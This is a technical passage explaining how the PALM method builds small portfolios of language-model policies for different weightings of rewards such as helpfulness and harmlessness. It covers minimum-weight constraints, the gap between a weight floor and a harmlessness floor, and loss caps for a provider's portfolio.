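Two to four policies were enough to get within a few per cent of the best p-mean in all three problems. But an oracle call in these experiments only picked the best policy from a finite set that the researchers had already trained. Making 43 calls to find four policies would be hard to justify if each call meant training a language model. The guarantee also depends on accurate calls. With a target of 0.9, an eight-policy portfolio for the taxi problem reached only 0.87, probably because the learning algorithm did not find exact optima.

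### Which weightings should a provider offer?

A portfolio that covers every weighting must cover users who give harmlessness no weight. Suppose the second reward measures harmlessness instead of brevity, so A scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. If the provider allows a loss of at most 0.1, the portfolio must include A, but only because of weightings that put less than about 0.14 on harmlessness. If the provider requires a weight of at least 0.15 on harmlessness, B and C are enough.

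In the PALM paper, Kim and colleagues suggest restricting the weightings by running the algorithm only on the faces of the simplex that users plausibly need. Of the 3,876 faces that combine four of the 19 rewards, 816 include harmlessness.

A minimum weight shrinks the region further. The calculation follows from the definitions and is not a published theorem. Let harmlessness be reward 1 and m its minimum weight. Every allowed weight vector sets aside m for harmlessness and divides the remaining 1 − m among all d rewards in some proportions u, which are themselves a weight vector. Now define new rewards

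r'_i = m·r₁ + (1 − m)·r_i.

A policy's value at the allowed weighting equals its value at u under the new rewards, with the same penalty. PALM can therefore run unchanged on the new rewards, and its guarantee then covers exactly the allowed weightings.

If one of d rewards must have a weight of at least m, the allowed weightings form a copy of the whole simplex scaled by 1 − m, which fills a share (1 − m)^(d−1) of the original. For m = 0.2, this share is 80% with two rewards, 51% with four and 13% with ten. If every reward has a minimum weight, the scaling factor is 1 minus the sum of the minimums. On a grid with steps of 0.1 and four rewards, a minimum of 0.2 for harmlessness reduces the number of weightings from 286 to 165, and a minimum of 0.1 for every reward reduces it to 84.

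The number of policies needed can fall faster than the size of the region. If both weights in the A, B and C example must be at least 0.3, C is the best policy at every allowed weighting, so one policy is enough.

But a minimum weight on harmlessness is not a minimum level of harmlessness. At weights of (0.75, 0.25), A is still the best of the three policies despite its harmlessness score of 0.2. More generally, suppose there is no penalty and G is the most that the other rewards' weighted average can gain over the safest available policy. If a portfolio member loses at most δ at a weighting with harmlessness weight m, its harmlessness can be below that of the safest policy by as much as

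[(1 − m)·G + δ]/m.

With m = 0.2, G = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall can be 0.65. The portfolio's tolerance, δ, accounts for 0.25 of this because it is divided by the small weight m.

A provider can require a minimum level directly, for example by accepting only policies with an average harmlessness of at least 0.5. This rules out A at every weighting. PALM's guarantee applies to any class of policies, so it still holds if the oracle returns the best policy that meets the requirement. An average can hide rare but serious failures, so the provider would still need to test the remaining policies.

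The provider can cap the loss at every weighting it offers, then use what it knows about its users to choose the portfolio with the highest average value for them among those that meet the cap. If it has room for one policy and offers weights from 0.1 to 0.9 on the first objective, it would choose C under a cap of 0.2. It would choose A only if it were willing to let some users lose 0.56.
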